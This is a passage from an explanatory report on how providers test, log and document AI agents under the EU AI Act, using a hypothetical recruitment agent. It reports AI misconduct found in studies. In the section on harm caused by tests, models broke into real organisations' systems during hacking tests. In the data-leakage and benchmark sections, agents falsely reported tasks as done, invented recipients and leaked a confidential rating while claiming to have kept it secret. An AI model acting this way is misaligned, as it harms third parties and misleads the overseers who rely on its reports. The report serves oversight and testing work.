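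Article 9(8) requires testing before the system goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A metric is the quantity the provider measures, such as the share of e-mails that reach the wrong person. A probabilistic threshold is the result the system has to achieve, such as a rate below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The Act gives no figures, so the provider has to set its own before it sees the results.

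Article 9(7) allows testing in real-world conditions under Article 60. In the Act's original 2024 text, such testing requires, among other things, a plan approved by the authority, a time limit, the informed consent of the people involved, and a way to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Because of the last condition, a provider piloting the recruitment agent with real applicants would have to hold back the agent's letters and let recruiters decide without them.

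The draft standard on risk management covers testing in clause 8, between risk evaluation and risk control. The clause has headings for the test plan, real-world testing, and the monitoring and reporting of tests. *AI Risk Management* defines the test plan as a written document that sets out the objectives, the means of achieving them and a schedule. It notes that the final test report "may contain statistical analysis". A provider probably could not meet a probabilistic threshold for an agent without such analysis.

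### Why one successful run proves little

An agent can respond differently to the same request each time, because a language model usually generates its output partly at random. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models the same 19 office tasks ten times each. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the models.

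Yagubyan compared every pair of runs of the same task on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The sequence of tools scored 0.87 on average, but the values the models passed to those tools scored only 0.69. For deliberately vague requests, such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, the score for those values fell to 0.52. These were older models, so the pattern is more informative than the exact scores.

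Yagubyan calls the variation in values benign because it did not predict whether a run succeeded. That conclusion is reasonable for a search that an agent can phrase in two ways, but risky for an e-mail tool, where one of the values is the recipient's address.

Developers can often reduce the randomness, but this does not make an agent fully repeatable. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task, with the randomness set to zero wherever the model allowed it, and the results still varied. One likely cause is rounding differences in the server's calculations, which can depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

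One measure of how consistent an agent's outcomes are on a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Over five runs, an agent scores 1 if all succeed, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so an assessor needs the success rate as well to judge whether a system "performs consistently" in the sense of Article 9.

### How many runs are enough?

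Small error rates add up over a long task. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and the steps are independent, it has an 82% chance of completing 20 steps without error but only about a 13% chance of completing 200. To complete 20 steps without error 99% of the time, it would have to average no more than about one error in every 2,000 steps.

Testers can count failures over whole runs instead of estimating each step. If an agent fails in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, this chance drops below 5% at 2,995 runs. A provider that completes about 3,000 runs without a failure can therefore state, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. When no runs fail, the upper limit at this confidence level is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

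| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Expected failures in 50,000 applications at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | About 12,900 |
| 100 | 3% | About 1,500 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | About 150 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | About 50 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | About 5 |

The right-hand column gives upper limits, and the true number could be far lower. But a provider that expects 50,000 applications a year could complete 3,000 test runs without an error and still be unable to rule out sending 50 people's details to strangers each year.

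A good agent can also fail this test by bad luck. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the threshold, it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 3,000 runs. The provider can plan for this with a larger test that allows one failure, which takes about 4,740 runs to support the same claim, but it has to choose that design in advance. If the provider repeats the 3,000-run test until one attempt has no failures, the 95% figure is no longer valid. If the provider changes the agent to fix a failure, the agent has a new configuration and the count starts again.

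### When the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that runs are independent, that the test applications resemble the real ones, that the agent stays the same and that the tester notices every failure, but any of these assumptions could be wrong.

Suppose the provider gets 3,000 runs by testing the agent ten times on each of 300 CVs. An agent that handles a CV correctly once will probably do so again, so the repeats add less evidence than new CVs. Statisticians often correct for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per CV and ρ is the correlation between results for the same CV. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 545 independent runs, and the upper limit rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%.

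Benchmark results suggest that this correlation can be strong. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical work and had each agent attempt the same tasks three times. On one class of tasks, 11 of the 13 agents got no task right on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11% of them. *DMAIC-Bench* attributes this to failures that recur when the agent tries again.

A single fault can cause many failures at once. For example, a file converter might drop the second column of two-column CVs, so every applicant who uses that layout appears to have less experience than they do. If the test set contains no such CVs, even 30,000 clean runs will not reveal the problem.

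The mix of inputs can also change after release. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of scanned CVs and 0.01% of all others. If 2% of the test CVs are scans, the overall failure rate is about 0.03%, below a threshold of 0.1%. For an employer that receives 20% of its CVs as scans, the same agent's failure rate would be about 0.21%, about seven times as high.

The calculation is least suited to deliberate attacks. An applicant who finds a hidden command that works can share it with thousands of others, so the average failure rate on honest CVs does not predict how often the agent will fail once the command spreads.

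### What repeated tests have found

The best recent evidence on business tasks comes from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and several universities. It introduces 507 tasks in retail, travel, car insurance, internal support at a bank, and IT and personnel support at a consultancy. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated customer or employee and uses simulated business tools. A program then checks whether the agent left the right records in the database and changed nothing else. Each model attempted each task 20 times.

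| Model | Success rate per attempt | Tasks completed on all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

The average success rates don't show most of the difference between these models. Claude Opus 5 succeeds only slightly more often per attempt than Kimi-K3, but it is dependable on almost three times as many tasks. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89% of tasks at least once, so it would have looked excellent in a demonstration that allowed retries.

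The first row also shows that runs of the same task are far from independent. If every attempt at every task had a 66.5% chance of success, Claude Opus 5 would have completed all 20 attempts on about 0.03% of tasks. It did so on nearly half, so its failures were concentrated in the rest. A provider can therefore look for the kinds of task that fail and exclude them from the intended purpose. For the same reason, a new test case is usually more useful than another run of an old one.

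Performance varied a lot by type of work. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of retail attempts but only 50% of travel booking attempts, so a provider whose agent has a specific purpose should not rely on a general benchmark score. Many failed attempts ended cleanly after valid changes to the database. In about 10% of failures, averaged across models, the agent completed a change but it was the wrong one, and sometimes the agent reported that the task was complete. A tester who read only the agent's last message could have counted such a run as a success.

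These tasks are hard by design, and the agents lacked the narrow limits that a finished product might have, so the recruitment agent could do much better. But the simulated users were cooperative, and real applicants and recruiters may not be.

To see whether newer models are more reliable, Rabanser and colleagues tested models released over about two years on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. Accuracy rose considerably, but the researchers' combined reliability score improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. The models coped well with simulated technical faults, such as a tool that timed out, but many did worse when the researchers rephrased the instructions. A provider can test for this with little effort by giving the agent several versions of the same job description.

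Their study used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer service benchmark because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, including wrong answer keys. A provider that writes its own test cases can make the same mistakes, so someone should check the expected answers before using them to judge an agent.

They also kept safety violations out of the combined score, because an average can hide a rare but severe failure. The recruitment agent's provider should likewise set separate thresholds for leaking an applicant's data and for proposing an inconvenient interview time.

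Most benchmarks for agents that operate a computer's screen still report single runs, according to *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026). The paper also recommends comparing versions of an agent task by task, since an update can make the agent worse at something it used to do reliably without changing the overall score.

### What government institutes have found

Government AI institutes have run joint tests of agents, mainly to learn how to test them. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one that involved institutes or public bodies from eight countries and the European Commission. One strand tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist fraud, using 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran another strand that tested cybersecurity (European Commission, *AI Office contributes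 to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025).

In the first strand, two models acted as agents with simulated tools. The larger model passed between 33% and 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller passed between 14% and 35%. These low scores do not measure safety alone, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or could not use the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent could not use the tools. Each result comes from a single run. With 156 tasks, a score of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so small differences between languages could be due to chance.

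The exercise also tested whether language models can judge agents. This matters because checking 3,000 runs by hand, at five minutes each, would take 250 hours. One model disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both tended to be more lenient than the reviewers. If an automated judge detects only 80% of failures, 3,000 apparently clean runs support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 800 instead of 1 in 1,000. A provider can estimate the share of failures the judge detects by planting known failures among the runs.

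The Singapore and Korea institutes followed up with a smaller and more realistic test. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026), three agents each attempted 12 routine tasks ten times, with nobody attacking them. In two of the tasks, the agents prepared for new employees using files that also held passwords, health information or salaries.

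Each institute built its own test software and ran all 12 tasks. On the six tasks that Singapore designed, the best agent was fully correct and fully safe in 58% of runs in Singapore's set-up but 35% in Korea's, even though the model, tasks and scoring criteria were the same. An authority that repeats a provider's test with its own software could therefore get a very different figure even if neither side made a mistake. A test report needs to describe the surrounding software, the simulated users and the judge as well as the agent.

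Agents met most individual criteria, including 74% to 94% of those for correctness, but one lapse was enough to fail a run. Some of the lapses would be serious in recruitment. When preparing for new employees, agents sent messages to email addresses they had invented instead of looking them up. One agent told a new employee that the staff handbook was attached when it was not. In a refund task, an agent told a customer their internal risk rating, then reported that it had kept the rating secret.

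Baek and colleagues also counted how often an agent never reached the point where it could have leaked anything. In one group of runs, this applied to 19% of the safety criteria. Without that count, an agent that gives up early can look safer than one that finishes the task.

### Simulated tools, sandboxes and live systems

Choosing a test environment means trading control against realism. A simulated tool only imitates a service. A sandbox is an isolated environment that can run real software, such as a copy of the provider's mail gateway with no outside connection. A live test uses the actual service.

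| Environment | What it is good for | Main weakness | Use for the recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tools | Thousands of repeatable runs | The imitation may differ from the real tool | Measure how often the agent picks the wrong recipient |
| Sandbox | Finding faults in how real components work together | Outside services and people are missing | Check that the real mail gateway blocks unapproved letters |
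| Live system | Seeing real inputs and how recruiters behave | Mistakes can affect real people | Run a pilot beside the normal process, with outgoing mail blocked |

Simulations can mislead when they don't match the real tools. In the exercise that Seah and colleagues describe, a simulated search tool for the code site GitHub did not support common search commands, so agents that used the real site's commands had difficulty. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently, which limits what any result in an artificial setting can show about real use.

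Live tests avoid some of these problems but can have real consequences. Korea's set-up included a real workspace on the messaging service Slack, where other users could see what the agents posted. In its flight-booking task, one agent claimed to see a payment confirmation that had never appeared, then added two flights to a real calendar.

A provider will usually need all three environments. Simulations can supply enough runs for statistical analysis, a sandbox can test the controls, and a small pilot can show whether the test applications resemble those that employers receive. A pilot with a few dozen applicants is far too small to establish a low failure rate by itself.

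### When the test causes the harm

In 2026 several AI companies found that their agents had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. On 30 July Anthropic reported that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the models were doing a "capture-the-flag" exercise, a standard hacking test. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company helping to run the tests, had left the test environment connected to the internet.

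According to Anthropic's September report on these incidents, the instructions told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. The models also ran without the cybersecurity safeguards of the released products, as is normal for such tests. By then Anthropic knew of a fourth incident. *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) traces it to the same misconfiguration. Anthropic also judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Correcting the network settings would therefore have prevented these break-ins but left a problem in the models. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, to investigate the incidents independently, with access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents.

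Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the model had found information online and guessed login details that it believed were within the scope of the test.

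Such events can be rare enough for a large test to miss. According to the news site Forkast, Anthropic found its first three incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about one run in 23,500. At that rate, a test of 3,000 runs has a 12% chance of including at least one such run. But the rate is based on all the runs Anthropic reviewed, so it does not show how a model behaves once it has a live connection.

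A provider should therefore do a hazard analysis of the test before starting it. For the recruitment agent, the hazard might be a test set made from old applications that still contain real addresses. Connecting the test to the live mail service would create a hazardous situation. The harm could be thousands of false rejection letters sent in an afternoon to people who had applied years earlier.

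The 2026 incidents suggest some controls. The network itself has to block internet access, because telling the agent that it has none does not stop it from connecting. Testers should confirm the block before each batch by trying a connection that ought to fail. The provider can also use invented applicants with addresses that cannot receive mail. Someone should monitor the logs during the test and be able to stop it, since Anthropic found its incidents later, by reviewing old runs.

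Article 2(8) of the AI Act, as reproduced in the legal database ETO AGORA, exempts testing from the Act's rules before a system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. It is less clear what applies when a laboratory test accidentally affects the real world. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing. Data protection law applies in any case, so the exemption would be of little help to a provider that sent applicants' details to strangers during a test.

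### Claims that a test report can support

A test report is most convincing when its claims stay close to what the testers did. The examples below assume that the provider ran each test and got a good result.

| A report can support | The same test cannot support |
|---|---|
| In 3,000 independent runs on this mix of applications, no letter went to the wrong person, so the rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence | The agent never writes to the wrong person |
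| Adding a career gap to otherwise identical applications changed scores by less than the limit set beforehand | The ranking is fair to every group |
| The agent resisted these 500 hidden commands | Nobody can manipulate the agent |
| The mail gateway blocked every unapproved letter in the test | Recruiters notice bad letters before they approve them |
| This configuration met its thresholds in March | The agent will meet them after the provider replaces the model |

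The claims on the right may still be true. Some need a different test, such as one that gives recruiters a realistic pile of letters that includes a few bad ones. Others need monitoring after release. No test of this kind can establish the claims containing "never" or "nobody".

When a threshold is too strict to test directly, the provider can often change the design. Suppose it wants fewer than 1 letter in 20,000 to reach the wrong person. Testing the whole agent would take about 60,000 runs without an error. But 600 error-free runs could show that the agent picks the wrong recipient less than once in 200 letters. The provider could then send 300 deliberately misaddressed letters to the mail gateway and, if the gateway stopped them all, conclude that it misses fewer than 1 in 100. Together, the two limits put the rate of misdelivered letters below 1 in 20,000 after 900 tests, with at least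 90% confidence that both limits hold.

Testing the gateway with deliberate errors works only if those errors resemble the agent's real ones and the gateway does not make the same mistakes as the agent. For example, if both take the address from an applicant's file and that address is wrong, the gateway will approve the misaddressed letter.

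## What evidence can authorities request under the EU AI Act?

Authorities can request a high-risk system's technical documentation, its logs and the data sets used to develop it. They can also request its source code, under stricter conditions. The provider of the recruitment agent has to keep this evidence ready, because an authority may ask for it years later, perhaps after a rejected applicant complains of discrimination. The provider does not submit any of it for approval before the agent goes on sale.

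The Act does not mention tool manifests or define autonomy levels. Providers therefore have to work out which records of an agent's tools, approvals and actions would meet requirements written for AI systems in general. Authorities cannot demand a file on the recruitment agent under those requirements until 2 December 2027.

### Who can ask, and for what

Market surveillance authorities are the public bodies that check products already on sale in each EU country. They have general powers under an older product-safety law, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, and the AI Act adds powers specific to AI. Other bodies have narrower rights.

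| Who | When | What |
|---|---|---|
| Any competent authority (Article 21) | On a reasoned request | Information and documents that demonstrate conformity, and logs under the provider's control |
| Market surveillance authority (Article 74) | Where its tasks require it | Full access to the documentation and to training, validation and testing data; source code under two further conditions |
| Notified body (Annex VII) | While it assesses a system | Documentation, data sets and further tests; the trained model as a last resort |
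| Bodies that protect fundamental rights (Article 77) | Where their mandate requires it | Documents, through the market surveillance authority; a test of the system if the documents are insufficient |
| AI Office (Articles 75 and 75a) | For systems it alone supervises | Everything a market surveillance authority can get, plus access to the system and explanations of it |

Article 21, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers ordinary requests for information. The authority must give its reasons, and the provider must reply in a language the authority can easily understand. A provider that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones.

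No notified body assesses the recruitment agent, but a national equality body may well want documents about it. Since the 2026 amendment, an equality body requests these from the market surveillance authority, which must get any it does not already hold from the provider or the employer.

The amendment also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most systems whose provider developed the general-purpose model inside them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text. If the software company builds its recruitment agent on another company's model, it answers to a national authority, but the AI Office would supervise an identical agent sold by the model's developer.

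The AI Office can ask a company for evidence by simple request, which the company may decline, or by formal decision. If the company ignores a decision, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

Employers also hold evidence and must cooperate with authorities, whose market surveillance powers cover them as well as providers. A city council that used the recruitment agent would also have to assess the agent's effect on fundamental rights before first use and notify the authority of the results. Most private employers would not have to do this assessment, because for recruitment Article 27 covers only public bodies and private companies that provide public services.

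### The technical documentation

The provider must draw up the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and keep it up to date. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 11* page, the documentation must show that the system complies and give authorities the information they need to assess it. It therefore needs an argument supported by evidence, not just product descriptions.

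The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation under nine points, from the intended purpose to the plan for monitoring the system after sale. Providers must include this information only "as applicable to the relevant AI system", so a provider of a software-only product can omit hardware photographs but must still describe the agent's connections to other software.

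Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger "small mid-caps", may supply these elements on a simplified form that the Commission must produce. The form could suit a conventional ranking program better than an agent. If it had only one box for connections to other software, a provider could fill it in with "e-mail, web search and calendar" without describing what the agent can do with them. Attaching the tool manifest would supply that description.

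Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation, the quality management records and the declaration of conformity for ten years after the system goes on the market. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who keeps a copy of the documentation and the declaration for the same period.

### Logs, and who holds them

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* lists three purposes for these logs: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and helping the deployer monitor the system in use.

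The Act sets a minimum list of log entries, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification systems. The recruitment agent's provider must decide which events serve the three purposes. A log that recorded only recruiters' sign-ins would be automatic, but nobody could use it to find out why an applicant received the wrong letter.

The public part of CEN's draft logging standard, prEN 18229-1, gives a better test. It defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning to check that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. For an agent, this would require recording its actions along with the tools available and the approval rules in force at the time.

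The draft also counts the absence of an expected change as an event. This matters for approvals, because an investigator would look for letters sent without the expected click. The draft's examples come mostly from sensors, system performance and data storage. None is a tool call, but a tool call fits the general definition, and the draft presents its examples as possibilities.

Providers must keep logs for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and deployers have a matching duty. Each duty covers only the logs under that company's control. For the recruitment agent, the software company may hold the tool calls, the employer the approvals, and an outside mail service the delivery records. An authority that asks only the software company could therefore miss the approvals and delivery records.

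The provider's written agreement with its suppliers can close this gap by giving the provider access to their records. The 2026 amendment made failure to meet this contract duty punishable by a fine. The exemption for free and open-source tools does not extend to general-purpose models.

Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs, because an applicant might learn only a year later that colleagues with career gaps were also rejected. Where harm is irreversible, the logging draft would require the provider to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. A rejection probably counts as irreversible, because nobody can take it back and the job soon goes to someone else.

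### Data sets, source code and the model

The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 74* page gives market surveillance authorities full access to the training, validation and testing data used to develop a high-risk system, where relevant and necessary for their work. For many agents, this power provides less data because a software company that buys its language model does not hold the model's training data. The company can still hand over its own test job applications, and an authority can check whether they resemble real ones and include people with career gaps.

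Source code has stronger protection. An authority can demand it only if it needs the code to assess conformity and has either exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient. For the recruitment agent, the most revealing code is probably in the mail gateway, because the provider enforces its approval rule there. An authority could first ask for a demonstration of the gateway, then demand the code if the results were inconclusive.

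It is less clear whether the instructions that the provider writes for the model count as source code or documentation. They are ordinary text, but they control the agent much as code controls a conventional program. An authority can ask for documentation straight away, but it has to meet both conditions before seeing source code. Treating the instructions as documentation is better supported, because Annex IV requires the file to explain the system's general logic and key design choices, and a reader could hardly judge these for an agent without its instructions.

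CEN's draft cybersecurity standard prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*, published for comment in May 2026, suggests the same conclusion. It defines a system's configuration as including "system prompts", the technical name for such instructions, and the system's settings for connecting to other software. That definition has no legal force yet, and the draft covers only cybersecurity.

Under Annex VII, notified bodies can get access to the trained model and its parameters if every other reasonable means of checking conformity has failed. This goes further than the powers of market surveillance authorities under Article 74, which mentions source code but not the model. However, a provider that uses a model through another company's online service cannot supply the parameters because it does not have them.

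### Monitoring and incident reports

Some evidence reaches authorities without a request. Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale, including its interaction with other AI systems where relevant. The plan for this monitoring is part of the technical documentation. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the plan by 2 September 2027, three months before the rules for Annex III systems apply.

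The provider must also report serious incidents. The Act's definition covers death and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* sets these deadlines:

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware |
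| Death | 10 days after becoming aware |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware |

The recruitment agent's most likely serious incident is discrimination, which falls under the 15-day limit. It is hard to recognise because no single rejection reveals it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early warning system that helps authorities find harmful patterns. For an agent like this one, reporting will provide early warning only if the provider is already looking for such patterns.

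After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay. It must inform the authorities before its investigation alters the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. Rewriting the agent's instructions, clearing its memory or switching to a newer model could destroy evidence, so the provider should save the configuration and logs first. In the meantime, it can block outgoing mail to protect applicants while leaving the faulty agent intact.

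### From the Act's wording to records of an agent

The table below separates three kinds of evidence for the recruitment agent. The left column matches each item to the Act's wording, the middle column gives what a provider can reasonably infer from that wording, and the right column lists useful records the Act does not require.

| What the Act names | What follows for an agent | Recommended practice only |
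|---|---|---|
| How the system "interacts with, or can be used to interact with" outside hardware or software (Annex IV, point 1(b)) | A tool manifest listing every tool and the service behind it | A hash and a reversibility grade for each tool |
| "Cybersecurity measures put in place" (point 2(h)) | Permission records: what each tool may reach and which software enforces the limit | A dated history of every permission granted or withdrawn |
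| An assessment of "the human oversight measures needed" (point 2(e)) | The automation boundary: which actions need approval and who can change that | An autonomy level on a named scale |
| "Automatic recording of events" (Article 12) | Action traces: each tool call, its values and its result | Independent records of what changed in outside systems |
| Recording of events relevant to risk and to the deployer's monitoring (Article 12) | Approval records: who approved which action, and when | What the recruiter could see, how long it was open and the reason for the decision |
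| "Test logs and all test reports dated and signed" (point 2(g)) | Test reports for the assessed configuration, with the number of runs and failures | Complete transcripts and test software that an authority can run again |

The case for the tool manifest is the strongest. Annex IV, point 1(b), covers software that is "not part of the AI system itself", while point 2(c) requires a description of how the system's own components fit together. A provider would therefore have to describe the connection to the mail service whether or not it treats the service as part of its system. Point 2(a) also mentions "tools", but it concerns third-party tools used to develop the system, so it is a weaker basis for listing the tools an agent calls.

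The requirement to log approvals is easier to dispute, but the argument against it is weak for any agent whose safety depends on approval. Article 12 expressly requires logs for remote biometric identification to identify the people who verify a result, so a provider of recruitment software could argue that legislators deliberately left this requirement out for other systems. But the provider relies on the recruiter's approval to keep the risk acceptable. If the log omits approvals, neither the provider nor the employer can tell when that control has failed, which defeats two of the article's three purposes.

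The cybersecurity draft adds some structure to the permission records. Its documentation clause has headings for the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks, for technical measures and testing, and for the instructions for use. A provider would record "the mail gateway checks recipients" alongside the threat it addresses (a hidden command in a CV) and the test that showed the check worked. CEN also lets a provider replace a technique it cannot reasonably attain if it justifies the alternative in the documentation. An authority could then request that justification.

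### What a useful action trace contains

An action trace records what an agent did, in order, with enough context for someone else to reconstruct it. Rerunning the agent can't replace the trace, because the same input can produce different actions. The software around the model should write the trace, since the model might omit or invent details.

Here is a hypothetical trace for one rejection letter:

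| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Vacancy 31, applicant 114 |
| Configuration | Model version, and hashes of the instructions, tool list and approval rules |
| Inputs | References to the CV and two saved web pages |
| Request | "send_email" on the recruitment mail server, with the recipient and text |
| Rule check | Recipient matched the applicant's file; message held for approval |
| Approval | Recruiter 7 approved at 15:58:02, after the message had been open for nine seconds |
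| Tool's reply | No confirmation before the connection timed out |
| Outside state | The mail service delivered one copy at 15:58:04 and another at 15:58:41 |
| Agent's report | "The rejection has been sent." |

The agent's report is true but doesn't show that the applicant received two letters. The tool's reply doesn't show this either, because the connection failed before the mail service could confirm delivery. Only the mail service's record shows the second letter. That record also points to a fault in the gateway, which let a repeated message through on an approval meant for only one message.

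A trace needs to include the state of outside systems because the agent's account is only text from the model, and agents sometimes report work they have not done. One agent said it had deleted a secret that was still on a mail server. A tool's reply is better evidence, but it may show only that the tool received the request. To establish what happened, an investigator compares the request, the reply and the record in the system that the action was supposed to change.

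Saving that record takes some planning. Web pages change, so the provider has to keep a copy of what the agent read. A calendar entry may change several times before anyone investigates, so the software should record the entry's state just before and after the agent's action. The trace must also include requests that the gateway refused. If an agent tried 40 times to write to an unknown address, the provider would want to know why, even though nothing was sent.

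Investigators need different records for the ranking because it changes nothing outside the agent. To test for bias, they need the scores of all 200 applicants, including the 192 who were not shortlisted. Even a complete trace of tool calls could omit the decision that did the most harm.

Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. On this view, the lack of a usable record of its behaviour is a reason to keep the agent off the market, whatever its test results.

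### Full logs and data minimisation

Complete traces of the recruitment agent would contain a lot of sensitive information, since each application could include an address, a work history and perhaps a mention of an illness. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires organisations to limit personal data to what their purpose needs and to keep it no longer than necessary. If the provider handled 50,000 applications a year and kept full traces for six months, it would hold about 25,000 applications at any time. If it kept them for two years, it would hold about 100,000.

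The AI Act doesn't override the GDPR. The duty to keep logs for six months applies unless data protection law provides otherwise, and the 2026 amendment restates that privacy law applies to personal data processed under the Act. A provider therefore cannot cite Article 12 to justify recording everything. It also cannot delete everything quickly on GDPR grounds, because the applicants whose privacy it protected would then have no evidence of discrimination.

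The amendment's new Article 4a helps a little by letting providers use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias if synthetic or anonymised data would not work. But they must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

Much of the conflict disappears if the trace refers to documents without copying them. The recruitment system already stores the CV, so the trace can hold its file number and a hash. An investigator can retrieve the CV and use the hash to check that nobody has changed it. This fails if the employer deletes the CV, since nobody can rebuild a document from its hash. Hashes also protect short entries such as names poorly, because anyone with a list of likely names could hash each one and look for a match.

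The provider can also set different retention periods for different records. It might keep tool calls, approvals and scores until the deadline for discrimination claims has passed, and delete message text sooner unless someone complains. It would have to explain these periods, because Article 19 requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose, usually at least six months. The logging draft covers log protection and privacy under one heading, which is sensible because a trace that everyone in the company can open is itself a hazard.

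### How much developers disclose now

Few developers publish this kind of evidence. The *2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents using public information and correspondence with developers. It found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card, which is a report on abilities and safety tests.

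These figures measure disclosure, so the developers may have run tests they did not publish. The sample covers leading agents, many sold for general use, and providers of narrow products such as recruitment software may behave differently. The AI Act would not make most of the missing evidence public, because authorities must keep what they obtain confidential. Still, the index suggests that an employer choosing an agent today will usually have to ask the provider for its test results.

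### Are documents enough, or should authorities run the agent?

The Act relies mainly on documents, which have advantages over running the agent. A file can cover thousands of test runs that an authority lacks the resources to repeat. It also shows the provider's reasoning, such as why it judged a risk acceptable, which an authority cannot learn by watching the agent. Running the agent can mislead, since Singapore's and Korea's test software gave very different success rates for the same agent.

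One reason for an authority to run the agent is that the provider writes the file. The provider may unknowingly copy a wrong tool description into it, like those Shi and colleagues found, and also chooses which tests to report. Because the provider assesses its own recruitment agent, an authority's test may be the first by anyone without a stake in the result.

Under the EU AI Act, a notified body that is not satisfied with a provider's tests must carry out its own. An equality body that finds the documents insufficient can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test. General product-safety law lets market surveillance authorities obtain and examine product samples, even under a cover identity, and Article 74 of the AI Act lets them do this remotely. An official could therefore test a hiring system by signing up as an ordinary employer and submitting invented CVs.

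The AI Office has the clearest power, because it can order a company to provide access to its AI system and explain it. Article 74 gives national authorities no equally explicit power. The recruitment agent's provider could therefore have a clearer duty to allow testing if it had also built the model, although the risk to applicants would be the same.

An authority's most useful tests would probably be small and aimed at particular claims in the file. A few runs can be enough to disprove a claim of safety. For example, a single unapproved letter getting through would disprove the claim that "the gateway blocks every unapproved letter". Showing that failures are rare takes many more runs. If an agent sent 5% of letters to the wrong person, 59 independent runs would have a 95% chance of exposing the problem. If it failed once in 1,000 letters, that chance would fall to about 6%, and the authority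 would have to rely on the provider's larger test and logs.

Authorities can run such a test only if they have the right version of the agent. Article 18 requires the provider to keep its documents for ten years but does not require it to keep the system working, and the model's supplier may withdraw that version of the model much sooner. An authority that investigates a 2028 complaint in 2031 might find that the assessed configuration no longer exists. The AI Office can order a company to retain data and documents, but that does not help if a supplier hosts the model and has switched it off. For older complaints, the action traces may be the only evidence of how the agent behaved.

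## What do other laws and regulators ask about agents?

Other laws and regulators call for much of the same evidence as the AI Act, but often from a different company and about a different kind of risk. The most detailed documents on agents come from Singapore, Spain and the United States, and none is binding in itself. The binding laws on privacy, cybersecurity, medical devices and finance don't mention agents, so companies have to apply general wording to tools and approvals, much as they do under the AI Act.

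### Singapore's framework

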